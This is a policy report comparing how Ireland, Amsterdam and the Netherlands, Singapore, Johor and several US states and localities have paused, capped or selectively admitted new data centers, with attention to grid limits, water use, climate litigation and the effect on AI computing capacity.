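EirGrid attributes the increase to the growth of data centers. Part of the first jump was probably also due to location, since Limerick is on the other side of the country from most data centers. But the losses kept rising across the three Dublin faults.

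EirGrid and SONI, its counterpart in Northern Ireland, calculate that 900 MW is the most demand they could lose at once and still manage the resulting surplus of power. That is almost 30 percent of the island's minimum demand. A large continental grid could spread the same surplus over many more power plants, but an island with few outside connections has to absorb most of it alone.

The margin below the limit is smaller than it appears in the table, because the same fault could also disconnect a cable exporting power to another grid. If a cable exporting 500 MW had failed during the May 2025 fault, the combined loss would have been 887 MW.

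EirGrid already takes precautions to stay below the limit. It restricts exports, manages batteries, and keeps conventional power plants and large spinning machines running to steady the frequency. It has also paused a plan to raise the cap on the share of the island's electricity that wind, solar and similar sources can supply at any moment from 75 to 80 percent. The delay forces wind and solar farms to waste more of the power they could produce. In April 2026, EirGrid warned that data centers could reach the 900 MW limit within months, after which it might have to make some of them cut their demand.

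### Demand caps for data centers that can't ride through a fault

On September 22, 2026, the CRU approved a rule that requires large customers on the transmission grid to stay connected during brief faults. EirGrid's *MPID 345 Fault Ride Through, RoCoF and Post Fault Active Power Recovery* (2025) still allows a data center to use backup power during the voltage dip, but requires it to return to at least 90 percent of its previous demand within half a second of the voltage recovering to 90 percent of normal. EirGrid first proposed 95 percent of previous demand, then lowered the figure after customers objected.

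The rule was due to take effect five weeks after the decision, but many existing data centers can't meet it yet. They can apply for an exemption, which lasts 24 months under a group process for data centers that connect before the end of 2026. Each has six months to submit a plan for complying.

According to Mondaq, the exemption comes with a cap on the monthly average power used by the part of a site that doesn't comply. Brief peaks can exceed the cap by up to 10 percent. A data center with a 50 MW cap could briefly reach 55 MW if its monthly average stayed at or below 50 MW. A peak of 60 MW would break the rules unless EirGrid had approved it in advance.

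These caps can restrict growth that the 2021 freeze allowed. A company with a contract for 100 MW may now have to stay below that amount until it upgrades its power systems. The cap doesn't apply to any part of the site that meets the new standard. The rule may eventually allow more data center growth, because sites that stay connected during faults don't add to the risk.

### Climate law, household costs and delay

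Three environmental groups, Friends of the Irish Environment, Friends of the Earth Ireland and ClientEarth, want the High Court to overturn the December 2025 policy. They object that it lets data centers run entirely on fossil fuels for their first six years and get 20 percent of their power from fossil fuels afterward. The Irish Times' *Environmental groups granted leave to challenge data centre policy* (2026) quotes Tony Lowes of Friends of the Irish Environment as saying the policy would lock the country into decades of emissions. Campaigners also argue that data centers will use new wind and solar power that could otherwise replace existing gas plants.

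The legal argument concerns the CRU's duty under a 2015 climate law to act consistently with the national climate plan. The groups say the CRU never considered whether its policy would push emissions above the country's legal limits. When the hearing opened on November 17, 2026, their barrister, James Devlin, asked how the CRU could have met its duty without considering those limits. He added that the CRU had acknowledged the link between its policy and climate targets in an earlier draft, according to The Irish Times' *High Court begins hearing challenge to data centre energy policy* (2026).

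The next day, the CRU's lawyers denied any breach and argued that the regulator's primary role is to protect security of supply (The Irish Times, *Utilities regulator denies that it breached climate legislation with data centre framework*, 2026). The judge reserved his decision, and no judgment had appeared by early December.

An earlier case about a data center near Ennis, in the west of Ireland, favors the CRU. Objectors challenged planning permission for a six-building campus with its own 120 MW gas plant. They argued that planners should have calculated how much room was left under the emissions ceiling and refused permission if the project would exceed it. The High Court rejected this argument and asked only whether the decision was within the range of outcomes that could be consistent, as far as practicable, with the climate law (Martin, 2026, *Data Centres, Climate Obligations, And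 Mathematical Argument Limitations*).

But the Ennis ruling doesn't settle the new case. It concerned planning permission for one site, whereas the CRU wrote rules for every future data center in the country, so it may find it harder to argue that national emissions limits were too general to affect its decision. The Ennis judge also gave weight to the developer's plan to offset its direct energy use by buying renewable power, while the CRU's policy lets a new site wait up to six years before using renewables.

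EirGrid acknowledges that its precautions against the fault problem affect consumers, which gives some support to the complaint that households pay. A household can therefore pay toward keeping the grid stable for data centers that connected years ago, and the new generation requirement doesn't change that. How much is still unclear. In its September decision, the CRU told EirGrid to provide better cost figures and a plan for phasing out the precautions, but the CRU couldn't say how many data centers would have to comply before the phase-out could begin.

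Developers and their advisers complain about delay. Mason Hayes & Curran's *New large energy user data centre grid connection policy* calls the December policy "long overdue", and DLA Piper's *New Irish Large Energy Users Connection Policy* (2026) refers to a "considerable wait". The policy lets developers apply again but adds steps, including getting planning permission for a power plant. EirGrid has warned that anyone who applies while the court case is pending does so at their own risk.

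Court challenges can also delay individual projects for years. The €1.6 billion Ennis project received planning permission in April 2024, but litigation delayed it by two years, according to The Irish Times' *High Court green light for €1.6bn Ennis data centre* (2026).

### What four years without new connections changed

The freeze seems to have limited construction much more than electricity use. Ireland had 900 MW of data center capacity operating in 2021 and another 255 MW under construction. The total of 1,155 MW almost exactly matches Dublin's capacity in mid-2025. The match is partly a coincidence, since the 2021 figures cover the whole country and come from a different source, but it suggests that companies finished what they had started and added little more. They could nearly double their electricity use because their average draw in 2021 was about 460 MW, roughly half of the capacity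 already built.

The freeze's clearest effect was delay. A developer without a contract in the Dublin area lost about four years and now needs more time to get permission for a power plant and build it. New entrants also face higher costs because they must finance generation and renewable projects that earlier data centers didn't need. Companies with unused contracts gained an advantage because they could expand while potential competitors waited.

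The effect on where data centers are built is harder to measure. The new policy gives developers a strong reason to build outside Dublin, but the Ennis project doesn't show that the freeze pushed data centers out of the city, and Irish electricity statistics don't identify projects that went abroad instead.

The freeze also didn't last long enough to test a firm limit on total capacity. In 2025, data centers drew about 875 MW on average, 79 MW more than in 2024. If they never used more than three quarters of the 2,000 MVA that EirGrid has contracted, they could keep growing at that pace for about eight years before needing new contracts.

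## Amsterdam and Singapore: from a halt to selective admission

Amsterdam and Singapore both stopped new data centers in 2019, and later limited total new capacity and chose which projects to admit. Ireland's 2025 policy, by contrast, is open to any developer who brings enough generation to a suitable site. Amsterdam now refuses nearly all large new sites, while Singapore holds competitions in which hosting AI computing counts in a company's favor.

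### The 2019 halt around Amsterdam

In July 2019 the councils of Amsterdam and Haarlemmermeer, the neighboring municipality around Schiphol airport, halted new data centers. Each used a preparatory decision (*voorbereidingsbesluit*), which freezes building and changes in land use for a year while a council writes a new zoning plan. Officials had to put building applications on hold, and nobody could object or appeal, according to Haarlemmermeer's official notice, *Voorbereidingsbesluit Datacenters* (2019). DatacenterDynamics reports that the industry had no warning.

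The councils turned to zoning because they had few other ways to refuse a project. Computable, a Dutch technology magazine, explained at the time that zoning plans already allowed data centers at many sites and that the grid companies had a legal duty to supply them. Dublin's freeze applied to grid connections instead of zoning.

The councils' reasons were land and electricity. Data centers were filling up Haarlemmermeer's business parks and using about 18 percent of all its electricity, and parts of the grid there were short of capacity, according to Gemeente Haarlemmermeer (2020).

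Amsterdam replaced the halt with a cap. In December 2020, its council chose the lowest of several growth options, 67 MW a year, or 670 MVA by 2030. New sites had to be in one of four zones: the port, Schinkelkwartier, Amstel III or the Science Park. Developers had to use energy and water efficiently and offer their waste heat for use elsewhere. They also had to set aside part of the ground floor for uses such as cafés or business space, Computable (2020) reported.

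The cap left little room for newcomers. Equinix and Global Switch, two large operators, had already agreed expansion plans with the city that would take up almost all of the permitted construction until 2025, according to Computer Weekly's *Amsterdam to open environmental talks with datacentres*.

The halt had no visible effect on construction while it lasted. About 71 percent of the floor area of Dutch data centers is in the Amsterdam region, according to the city's current policy (Gemeente Amsterdam, 2026).

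| Year | Floor area (square meters) | Growth on previous year |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 506,000 | |
| 2019 | 571,000 | 13% |
| 2020 | 650,000 | 14% |
| 2021 | 713,000 | 10% |
| 2022 | 762,000 | 7% |
| 2023 | 792,000 | 4% |

Growth was fastest in 2020, when the halt was in force for half the year. Developers were probably finishing buildings that already had permits, as they did around Dublin. The later slowdown could be a delayed effect of the halt and the cap, but the regional grid was also running out of spare capacity in those years, and national totals can't separate the two effects.

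### "No, unless"

Amsterdam's council adopted a second preparatory decision in November 2023 and made the restriction lasting through a new zoning plan in June 2025. The plan bans any new or expanded data center with more than 2,000 square meters of floor space and a connection above 5 MVA. Officials judge smaller ones case by case. The city describes its starting point as "no, unless", and the 670 MVA allowance no longer applies.

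A project in one of the four zones can still get a permit if the developer applied or began formal talks with the city before December 28, 2023. The deadline doesn't apply in Weesp, a town that merged with Amsterdam in 2022. These projects must also meet the city's conditions and provincial and national rules.

Land was again one of the main reasons. Limiting data centers would save the city from building three electrical substations, which would take up about 21,000 square meters plus space underground. A 40 MVA data center normally needs five cable circuits beneath the streets. The city would rather use that space for other things, such as housing. Water mattered much less, because data centers use about 1 to 1.5 percent of the local drinking water supply.

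The grid is more congested than it was in 2019. TenneT, which runs the Dutch high-voltage network, announced in October 2023 that its network in the province of North Holland was full. In principle, large customers there can't get a new or bigger connection until about 2032. National rules give priority on the waiting list to essential security services, housing, education and health care, but not to commercial data centers.

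In *DDA disapproves establishment decision by Municipality of Amsterdam*, the Dutch Data Center Association, the industry's trade body, compared the 2023 decision to "symbol politics" because the full grid was already blocking growth. That is a fair description before 2032 for a developer without a connection, but the zoning ban will still apply when grid capacity returns. The ban also lets planners leave out the three substations now, which they couldn't do if data centers were only waiting in the queue.

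Reports differ on when Amsterdam might reopen to data centers. NL Times (2025) reported that the city would look at the options again in 2030, while Computable reported that the ban would last through 2035. The city has said only that it can reconsider growth after grid upgrades planned under a framework for 2035.

### How much is still coming

The ban exempts projects started before the deadline. Gemeente Amsterdam's *Nota van beantwoording zienswijzen bestemmingsplan Datacenters* (2025), the city's replies to formal objections, estimates that these projects could add 350 MVA, though the total might turn out lower. Data centers in Amsterdam had contracts for about 150 MW in 2024, and their recorded peak demand added up to about 100 MW. The exempt projects could therefore more than triple the contracted total.

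Some data center projects in Amsterdam are moving ahead. Global Switch got a permit to expand in 2025, according to the regional environmental agency, Omgevingsdienst Noordzeekanaalgebied (2025). In the summer of 2026 the agency published a draft permit for a new Equinix data center, in *Ontwerpbesluit ter inzage gelegd* (2026). More than 500 people have joined a campaign against an Equinix project in the southeast of the city, which they say would bring "zero benefits to the area", according to DutchNews.nl's *Campaigners call for Amsterdam to pull plug on giant data centre* (2026).

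The bank ING expects the restrictions to take effect once these projects are complete. It found about 200 MW under construction and considered another 200 MW increasingly unlikely to be built, according to Computer Weekly's *Dutch datacentre growth stalls while hydrogen remains untapped*. An ING analyst quoted in NL Times' *Dutch economy faces billions in losses as Amsterdam data center expansion halts* said the existing data centers would eventually be full. Jobs and investment could then move abroad.

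### Can a city ration data centers?

Three operators, Global Switch, Equinix and Switch Datacenters, and the trade association objected to the draft plan. They argued that a city has no say over grid connections, which are a matter between the customer and the grid company. The city replied that it was regulating land and used connection size only to define which buildings the ban covers.

Global Switch and the trade association also relied on the European Union's Services Directive, which requires limits on where companies can set up to be non-discriminatory, proportionate and justified by an overriding public interest. The city answered that its plan met these tests and added a longer justification.

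Another objection concerned how the city would choose among developers. Dutch courts have held that a government that limits the number of permits must give everyone interested an equal chance to get one. Global Switch and Equinix argued that a cap on power created this kind of scarce right. The city replied that a zoning ban doesn't hand out permits. It also took the power to grant exceptions out of the plan itself and dropped the overall limit of 350 MVA it had proposed in the draft.

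The draft also referred to an "Amsterdam interest", which might have let officials judge what a project offered the city. The trade association complained that the phrase was unclear, and the city deleted it. The objections left Amsterdam with a simpler rule and less room to choose between projects. Developers qualify mostly by having started early enough, and the city runs no competition for the remaining capacity.

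### The national limit and a 99 MW exception

The Dutch government acted separately after criticism of Meta's plan for a massive data center at Zeewolde, in Flevoland province. Meta later abandoned the plan, NL Times reported. According to CMS's *Netherlands prohibits creating hyperscale data centres until national guidelines are passed*, the housing minister imposed a nationwide preparatory decision in February 2022 to stop anyone from building a hyperscale data center where the coming rules might not allow it. The minister renewed the decision twice, and a permanent rule followed on January 1, 2024.

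The rule bans new data centers only if they have both more than 10 hectares of built area and a connection of 70 MW or more, so a developer can avoid the ban by building upward. It exempts two areas, one in Groningen in the far north and one in Hollands Kroon, north of Amsterdam.

Microsoft will rent an entire data center site in Amsterdam's port district, which will have a 99 MW connection but only 2.2 hectares of built area because its three towers are 85 meters tall. The current housing minister, Boekholt-O'Sullivan, confirmed in *Vragen van de leden Kostić en Teunissen* (2026), her answers to two members of parliament, that the national ban would not cover the project even if the developer applied today. At the same density, a developer could fit about 450 MW on 10 hectares without breaking the rule, if the grid and local officials allowed it.

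Amsterdam's own restrictions also failed to stop the towers. The developer applied for a building permit in December 2019, during the city's first halt, and received it in November 2020, after the one-year halt had expired and the month before the council adopted its cap. The minister assumes that the developer secured its power contract around 2019, before the grid was full and housing had priority. She acknowledged that the project would leave less space and grid capacity for other development.

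Running at full load all year, the site would use about 870,000 megawatt-hours. The minister calculated that supplying this would take 22 of the newest offshore wind turbines.

Members of parliament were angry that the project could proceed while homes and businesses waited for connections. In February 2026 one of them, Pieter Grinwis, proposed a motion asking the government to tighten the thresholds. He pointed out that developers were going to build data centers in Amsterdam and Lelystad that were in effect hyperscale but fell outside the legal definition (Grinwis (2026), in *Motie van het lid Grinwis c.s*). Parliament adopted the motion, and in April the minister said the government would study what further rules it needed.

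Data centers used 4.6 percent of Dutch electricity in 2024, compared with 22 percent of Ireland's. The Netherlands as a whole could power more data centers, but not where developers most want to build them.

### Singapore reopens through competitions

Singapore also paused new data centers in 2019 because of the land and electricity they use and the resulting carbon emissions. It has very little spare land and gets most of its electricity from natural gas, so it can't easily send developers to a windier or emptier region.

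Sources differ on when Singapore's pause ended. *Annual Consultation Report Malaysia 2026* (2026), by AMRO, an economic research office for East Asian governments, dates the ban on large new data centers to 2019–2022. The government invited applications again in 2022 but didn't award any capacity until 2023, so Mingtiandi, a real estate news site, calls the pause a four-year moratorium.

The first competition awarded only 80 MW. One winner, DayOne, is building a 20 MW data center whose first phase was due to open in 2026, according to News Hub Asia's *Singapore’s DayOne breaks ground on first hyperscale data centre in Singapore*. On that schedule, its customers will have waited about seven years since the pause began.

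In 2024 the government's Green Data Centre Roadmap set a goal of at least 300 MW of additional capacity in the near term, with more for operators that used green energy. A second competition, for at least 200 MW, opened on December 1, 2025. Companies had until December 5 to register their interest, according to IMDA's *Call for Application* (2026), and until the end of March to submit a proposal.

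The law firm Withers lists the minimum technical requirements, which were stricter than in the first competition. At least half of a data center's power had to come from approved green sources. Its power usage effectiveness (PUE) had to be 1.25 or lower at full computing load, which means cooling and other overheads could use at most 25 percent as much power as the computers. The data center also needed the highest level of Singapore's green building certificate for data centers, and its computers had to meet a national efficiency standard.

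Meeting these requirements only made a proposal eligible. The Economic Development Board (EDB), which works to attract investment, and the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), which oversees the digital industry, then compared proposals on strategic value, economic contribution and sustainability. The first of their published goals was to strengthen Singapore's position as a trusted hub for AI and data center investment.

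On August 21, 2026, the agencies provisionally awarded 50 MW each to Digital Realty, Equinix, Keppel Data Centres and ST Telemedia Global Data Centres, chosen from more than 20 proposals. EDB and IMDA's *Four data centre proposals selected as part of second data centre* (2026) lists the winners' strengths, starting with "anchoring advanced compute capabilities in Singapore for technologies such as AI". The winners also promised to form research partnerships and to get more than half their power from green sources such as biomethane, low-carbon ammonia or hydrogen, and solar panels on the buildings. The power commitment may be the hardest to keep because some of those fuels are still scarce.

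All four must build on Jurong Island, an industrial island where a government agency is developing a low-carbon data center park. The agencies will consider whether to hold another competition in 18 to 24 months.

Singapore has awarded 280 MW in the two competitions, far less than the capacity of a single gigawatt campus. But 50 MW is enough for a serious AI system. Based on the earlier estimate for a 200 MW site, it could power roughly 12,500 to 17,500 of Nvidia's recent chips. Meta trained Llama 3 on about that many older chips.

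### What the pause did for Johor

The Malaysian state of Johor, across a narrow strait from Singapore, became the obvious alternative during the pause. By November 2025 it had approved 51 data center projects, of which 17 were operating and 11 were under construction, according to *Malaysia’s Data Centre Hub Tightens Approvals on Water Worries*, a Ground News digest of press reports. The law firm Pinsent Masons calls Johor Malaysia's dominant hub and puts investment there at tens of billions of dollars.

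AMRO says Singapore's ban "helped boost" this investment, but also points to Malaysia's appeal as neutral ground for American and Chinese companies. It compares electricity prices and water supplies across countries as well. In January 2025, Malaysia and Singapore also created a special economic zone to improve links between Johor and Singapore.

The timing doesn't show how much Singapore's pause contributed to growth in Johor. If the pause had been the main cause, that growth should have slowed once Singapore reopened. But Singapore reopened with only 80 MW, so most developers still had nowhere to build in Singapore. Worldwide demand for AI computing also rose sharply at about the same time.

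The second competition gives a better clue. It drew more than 20 proposals, which would total over 1,000 MW if each were for 50 MW. By then, Johor had been an established alternative with cheaper land for years. Some companies evidently still wanted to be in Singapore itself and would accept strict conditions to get in. If projects like theirs ended up in Johor, it was probably because of Singapore's limits.

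Even without a pause, Singapore would have struggled to find the land and power for many campuses of several hundred megawatts, so cheap land and electricity would probably have drawn them to Johor anyway. The pause therefore seems to explain some of Johor's early growth and its smaller sites better than it explains the largest campuses. Project counts can't show exactly how much of the growth the pause caused, because they don't record where each developer would otherwise have built.

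### Johor sets its own limits

Johor soon faced similar strain. By 2024 Malaysia's water regulator had received 101 data center applications in Johor and two other states, for a combined total of more than 808 million liters (213 million gallons) of water a day, according to the law firm Rajah & Tann Asia. That averages about 2 million gallons per project.

In November 2025 Johor state officials asked investors to postpone water-cooled expansions for at least 18 months, until mid-2027 (Kamil, 2025, *Johor Data Centres Told To Postpone Expansions Until 2027*). Later that month Johor stopped approving "Tier 1" and "Tier 2" data centers. A state official, Mohd Jafni Md Shukor, said they could use up to 50 million liters (13 million gallons) of water a day, as much as 200 times more than higher-tier sites (The Star, 2025, *Malaysia’s data centre hub tightens approvals on water worries*).

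The tier rule is a poor way to save water, because tiers in the industry's usual classification describe how well a data center can keep running when equipment fails, not how it cools its servers. The official's figure also seems too high for a basic facility. Even at Han and colleagues' upper estimate for a hot climate, a data center would need more than 250 MW of equipment to use that much water. Large AI developers are likely to build to a higher tier anyway, so the rule may hardly affect them.

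Johor's other conditions could matter more. Data centers must use reclaimed water and be built away from housing and commercial areas, according to W.Media's *Johor stops approving Tier 1 and Tier 2 data centers*. A committee of state and federal agencies reviews each project's location and its demand for water and electricity. Dry cooling would meet the water condition but increase electricity demand.

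### Who chooses, and what they ask

| Place | What the rule limits | How a large project gets in | Does the purpose of the computing matter? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amsterdam | Sites above 2,000 square meters and 5 MVA | It started before December 28, 2023, or is in Weesp | No |
| Netherlands | Sites above 10 hectares with at least 70 MW | It stays below one threshold or uses an exempt area | No |
| Singapore | Total new capacity, 200 MW in the latest round | It wins a competition | Yes, AI counts in its favor |
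| Johor | Lower-tier and water-cooled sites | A committee approves it | No |

Elected councillors made Amsterdam's decision, and opponents could contest it. The city published a draft, answered each objection in writing and changed the plan in response. Anyone with a direct interest could then appeal within six weeks to the Council of State, the country's highest administrative court, according to Gemeente Amsterdam's *Gewijzigde vaststelling paraplubestemmingsplan Datacenters Amsterdam* (2025). But filing an appeal didn't suspend the ban. The council also kept two annexes secret (Gemeenteraad Amsterdam's *Vaststellen van het bestemmingsplan Datacenters Amsterdam* (2025)).

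Singapore gave two government agencies much more freedom than Amsterdam has to choose among data center proposals. The agencies published their goals and the winners' general strengths, but no scores and no reasons for rejecting the other proposals. A rejected company that thinks they made a mistake therefore has little evidence to support its case. The agencies can also change their criteria between competitions, whereas Amsterdam has to amend a zoning plan.

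Dutch officials don't ask what a data center's computers will do. When Kostić and Teunissen asked how Microsoft would use the Amsterdam towers, the minister replied that the government didn't know and that customers had no duty to report it. The grid priority rules come closest to a test of purpose, because they let a data center move up the waiting list if an essential service such as a hospital needs it.

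Singapore does consider what a data center will be used for, and it uses its scarce capacity to attract advanced AI computing. A government that wanted less frontier AI could use the same kind of competition to reject such projects, but one short of land and power has an economic reason to favor the most valuable computing it can attract.

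## The United States: who has paused data centers, and on what terms

In the United States, states and thousands of local governments separately decide how much new data center capacity to allow, whereas in Singapore one government decides. By October 2026 nearly 500 towns, cities and counties, including Denver, had passed a moratorium or a ban, according to ABC 10 News' *Nearly 500 communities across the country have paused data centers* (2026). New York and Oregon have also stopped issuing some state permits, and Texas has stopped approving large grid connections.

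### How many places have paused data centers?

The latest national count, nearly 500, is also the highest. It covers measures that local governments have passed, so it probably includes some pauses that have since expired. Most are probably still in force, though, because most date from 2026 and the median length in Bommarito's survey was 365 days. Five hundred is little more than 1 percent of the roughly 39,000 counties, cities, towns and townships in the United States. But *Coming to a county near you* (Aton, 2026) reported in August that most states had at least one city or county that had moved to pause construction.

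Earlier counts were lower partly because the number of moratoria and bans was growing fast. Bommarito's April 2026 total of 222 included about 15 moratoria on other projects, such as solar farms, wind farms and batteries, and some pending proposals. Chang (2026) reports in *Local backlash led to more than 300 US data center bans* that by the end of June there had been more than 300 temporary and permanent data center bans since 2023, most of them in 2026.

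Local governments would have had to adopt about 60 moratoria a month to get from 300 to nearly 500 by early October, almost twice the pace Bommarito found in the first four months of the year. Opposition did grow quickly over the summer, but some of the increase may come from more thorough counting.

Other trackers give much lower totals. The Bipartisan Policy Center, a research organization in Washington, identified 54 local moratoria in a July 29 report, according to S&P Global (2026). The law firm Linklaters (2026) reported more than 100 adopted moratoria that summer. The National League of Cities found 76 local governments that had at least attempted a moratorium or permanent ban, including some whose attempts failed, such as Cheyenne, Wyoming. Route Fifty's *Many localities have tried data center moratoriums, tracker finds* (2026) calls that list far from exhaustive.

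These lower totals are best read as minimums. Researchers at Georgia Tech found almost 40 local governments with some form of moratorium in Georgia alone. In North Carolina, 56 municipalities had already adopted a moratorium when Mooresville approved its own in November, according to WFAE's *Mooresville approves 12-month moratorium on new data center projects* (2026). Together, the two states account for nearly 100, more than the League found in the whole country.

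Some measures are also hard to classify. St. Lawrence County, New York, passed a resolution in June urging its towns to consider moratoria but didn't impose one itself. Riverside, California, amended its code in November to state that existing zoning doesn't allow data centers, which keeps them out without a moratorium. Both places might therefore appear in a tracker of local actions but not in one limited to moratoria.

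### What the local pauses cover

Most local moratoria on data centers pause zoning or site approvals. Some withhold water or sewer service instead, and a few withhold electrical service, according to The Legal 500's *Data Centers And Local Moratoria* (2026). It describes a utility authority that halted water and sewer service to data centers at the unanimous request of the municipalities that govern it. Even a developer with the right zoning would then need another source of water.

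The table compares four temporary pauses with one permanent limit.

| Place | Instrument | Data centers covered | Length | Projects left alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeKalb County, Georgia | Halt on new permits | New data centers | July 2025 to June 2026, after an extension | A proposed campus in Ellenwood stayed under review |
| Montgomery County, Maryland | Halt on permits and a temporary zoning ban | 25 MW or more | 18 months | Projects with building permits |
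| Charlotte, North Carolina | City moratorium | New data centers | 150 days from June 2026 | Existing projects |
| Mooresville, North Carolina | Halt on new applications | New data centers | 12 months from November 2026 | Earlier applications |
| Trenton, Ohio | City charter amendment | Above 25 MW | Permanent | Smaller data centers |

Montgomery County applies its 25 MW threshold to the combined demand of a group of facilities, so a developer can't avoid the pause by splitting a 200 MW campus into ten 20 MW buildings. Council members want to use the 18-month pause to study effects on electricity rates, the Potomac River and nearby communities before they write permanent rules. They acted after a bill for a statewide pause stalled in a Maryland legislative committee in February.

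A short pause may hardly delay a large project. Charlotte's 150-day pause is less than half the time that the Maryland Tech Council's chart allows for even a quick rezoning, and a developer can keep working on designs and grid requests during the pause. The town board of East Fishkill, New York, adopted a three-year pause in June 2026, after a possible 1,000 MW campus appeared in the state's connection queue, according to WAMC's *Gov. Hochul, with AOC and Pat Ryan* (2026). A delay that long could persuade a developer to look for another site.

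Aton describes most local moratoria as time for officials to write development standards, but some councils use a pause as a step toward a permanent ban. CommercialSearch's *How Significant Is the Backlash Against Data Centers?* reports that Monterey Park, California, passed a 45-day moratorium in response to a proposed 49.9 MW data center, even though the developer had withdrawn the plan. Voters then approved a permanent ban with 88 percent in favor, according to McGuireWoods' *State and Federal Legislative Wave Reshaping Data Center Industry*. The National League of Cities lists two other permanent bans, in Marshall County, Indiana, and St. Charles, Missouri.

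Moreno Valley, also in California, is doing the same. On November 17 its council approved a 45-day pause, and the city attorney expects the council to extend it while the planning commission considers a ban. Councilwoman Cheylynda Barnard, who proposed the pause, said the city had to act before a developer arrived, according to KVCR News' *Moreno Valley, Riverside take steps to restrict data center development* (2026). Data Center Watch's *Briefing 09/24/2026* (2026) describes such measures as a growing trend among local and state governments.

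### Maine's veto

Maine's legislature was the first in the country to pass a statewide data center moratorium. Its bill, LD 307, would have paused data centers above 20 MW until November 2027 while a council studied their effects on the grid and ratepayers. Governor Janet Mills vetoed it on April 24, 2026.

Mills supported a temporary moratorium. She said she would have signed the bill if it had exempted a project already under way at the former Androscoggin Mill in Jay, according to the Rockefeller Institute of Government (2026). The mill had closed in 2023, and officials expected the data center to boost the local economy significantly. Mills still planned to set up a similar council to study data centers, according to Stateside's *The Rise of Data Center Moratoria*.

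The Rockefeller Institute found that 14 states had considered a moratorium by June, but only the bills in Maine and New York had passed. Maine's bill then failed over a single project. The proposed size thresholds ranged from 1 MW in Virginia to 100 MW in Minnesota, Oklahoma, Vermont and Wisconsin, and several bills had none.

The proposals also differed in how a pause would end. Oklahoma's would end in November 2029. South Carolina's would last until the legislature adopted a system of oversight. Virginia's would last until utilities had met every outstanding connection request, or until July 2028. Wisconsin's bill would also stop existing data centers from operating until they met certain conditions.

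### New York's order and the bill on the governor's desk

New York Governor Kathy Hochul opposed a moratorium in May 2026, saying she didn't want to be "inhospitable" to a growing industry, according to WXXI News' *Gov. Hochul once resisted a data center pause* (2026). On June 4 the legislature passed the Responsible Data Center Development Act, which included a moratorium. Hochul neither signed nor vetoed the bill, and on July 14 she issued her own pause, Executive Order 62. The law firm Foley & Lardner reports that one of her staff called the bill complicated and said the order was the fastest way to act while talks with the legislature continued.

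| | Executive Order 62 | The legislature's bill |
|---|---|---|
| Status | In force since July 14 | Awaiting the governor's decision by the end of 2026 |
| Threshold | 50 MW | 20 MW |
| What stops | Discretionary state environmental permits | Siting, construction and opening of new data centers |
| When the pause ends | When the state completes an environmental study | After one year |
| Other main provisions | Guidance for towns negotiating with developers | Permanent rules on power, rates, community benefits and wages |

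The order applies to data centers that can use 50 MW, even if they would use less at first. It pauses the Department of Environmental Conservation's discretionary permits, which require officials to use their judgment. A large campus will usually need at least one. For example, a 635 MW project proposed near Massena would probably need a state air permit for the exhaust from its 316 planned diesel generators.

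A commercial AI developer would have trouble qualifying for the order's exemptions for manufacturing, medical care, education and research. But it could still go ahead if it needed only local approvals, or if the department had deemed its application complete before July 14, however powerful the models it planned to train.

Linklaters and others describe the open-ended order as a one-year pause because Hochul has said the environmental study will take about a year. If the study takes longer, the pause will too, unless the governor changes the order.

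The legislature's pause would end after a year, but the Rockefeller Institute notes that the environmental report would be due no sooner than 18 months after the bill became law. Developers could start applying again at least six months before officials had the findings. The original bill called for a three-year pause, which would have avoided this problem.

The difference between the 20 MW and 50 MW thresholds matters little for the biggest projects, which exceed both. The Rockefeller Institute describes five recent proposals in New York, in Albany, Ilion, Lysander, Tonawanda and near Massena, that range from 180 to 635 MW. A possible campus in East Fishkill would be 1,000 MW. The lower threshold would mainly affect smaller regional data centers. Foley & Lardner warns that a developer who designs a site just below 50 MW to avoid the order could still face the 20 MW limit later.

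The bill's permanent rules could matter more than its one-year pause because their costs would continue after the pause ended. The rules would require data centers to generate their own power, some of it from renewable sources, and would create separate electricity and water rates for large sites. Developers would also have to fund benefits for the host community, including home energy upgrades, and pay prevailing wages, according to Best Law Firms' *New York State Legislature Passes First-in-the-Nation Data Center Moratorium*. Energy-efficiency goals would also apply to existing data centers.

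Technology companies prefer the governor's version. Julie Samuels, head of Tech:NYC, a trade group whose members include Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI, called Hochul's order "a pretty moderate position". The law firm Hodgson Russ thought the order made a veto of the bill likely (*Governor Hochul Signs First Statewide Data Center Moratorium in the U.S*). But Hochul had not acted on the bill by late November, according to WAMC's *WNYC's Jon Campbell discusses how Gov. Hochul has positioned herself* (2026).

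Hochul has described the rules she wants once her pause ends. Developers would supply their own power or pay more for electricity, receive no tax breaks and build only in communities that want them. They would also give the host community $1 million for each megawatt of demand. A 200 MW campus would owe $200 million, a modest addition to a project likely to cost billions. She therefore seems to be preparing to allow large data centers on stricter terms.

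Oregon's October pause on environmental permits doesn't have New York's 50 MW threshold. KLCC reported that Governor Tina Kotek also told the state's environmental agency to stop processing requests from cities and counties to change their wastewater permits to accommodate data centers. Otherwise, a developer might have avoided the pause by sending its wastewater to a city treatment plant. Kotek wants the legislature to consider new rules in its 2027 session.

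### Texas: permits resumed, grid approvals still paused

By August 2026, companies had asked to connect more than 1,800 large projects to the Texas grid, about 90 percent of them data centers. The requests totaled more than 474,000 MW, over five times the grid's record peak. Thomas Gleeson, who chairs the state's Public Utility Commission, said in June that "a lot of that load will not actually come here."

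On August 3 Governor Greg Abbott ordered an audit of the data centers in the queue. The grid operator, the Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), had already planned to check some of them, but Abbott changed the schedule and added requirements, according to *Texas will audit up to 300 projects, mostly data center proposals* (Cobler, 2026). The audit later grew to 465 projects. ERCOT asked developers about tax incentives, power and water use, and effects on neighborhoods.

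ERCOT paused two parts of the connection process on the day of Abbott's order. It delayed Batch Zero, its first study of many large requests as a group, as Walton (2026) also reported in *Facing an estimated 474 GW of interconnection requests, Texas hits pause*. It also stopped approving data centers and cryptocurrency mines of 75 MW or more to start drawing power, according to The National Law Review's *Texas Large Loads*. Even a fully built site could therefore be unable to switch on.

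The grid pause doesn't affect data centers that are below 75 MW or already running. It also doesn't stop those that never connect to the grid, such as a Microsoft site that Chevron plans to power directly. *Texas’ First Data-Center Permit After The Freeze Went To SpaceX’s $24B Starbase* (Kern, 2026) argues that most of what companies are actually building in Texas has both its own power supply and a customer. The pause may therefore hold back speculative projects more than the campuses that AI companies most need.

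On September 21, Abbott separately told the Texas Commission on Environmental Quality to stop issuing permits for data centers until ERCOT completed its review. The pause could also affect projects not connected to the grid, because gas plants need air permits. But environmental groups found that the commission had sent preliminary approvals to three gas projects within days of Abbott's letter. His press secretary replied that no permits had been approved.

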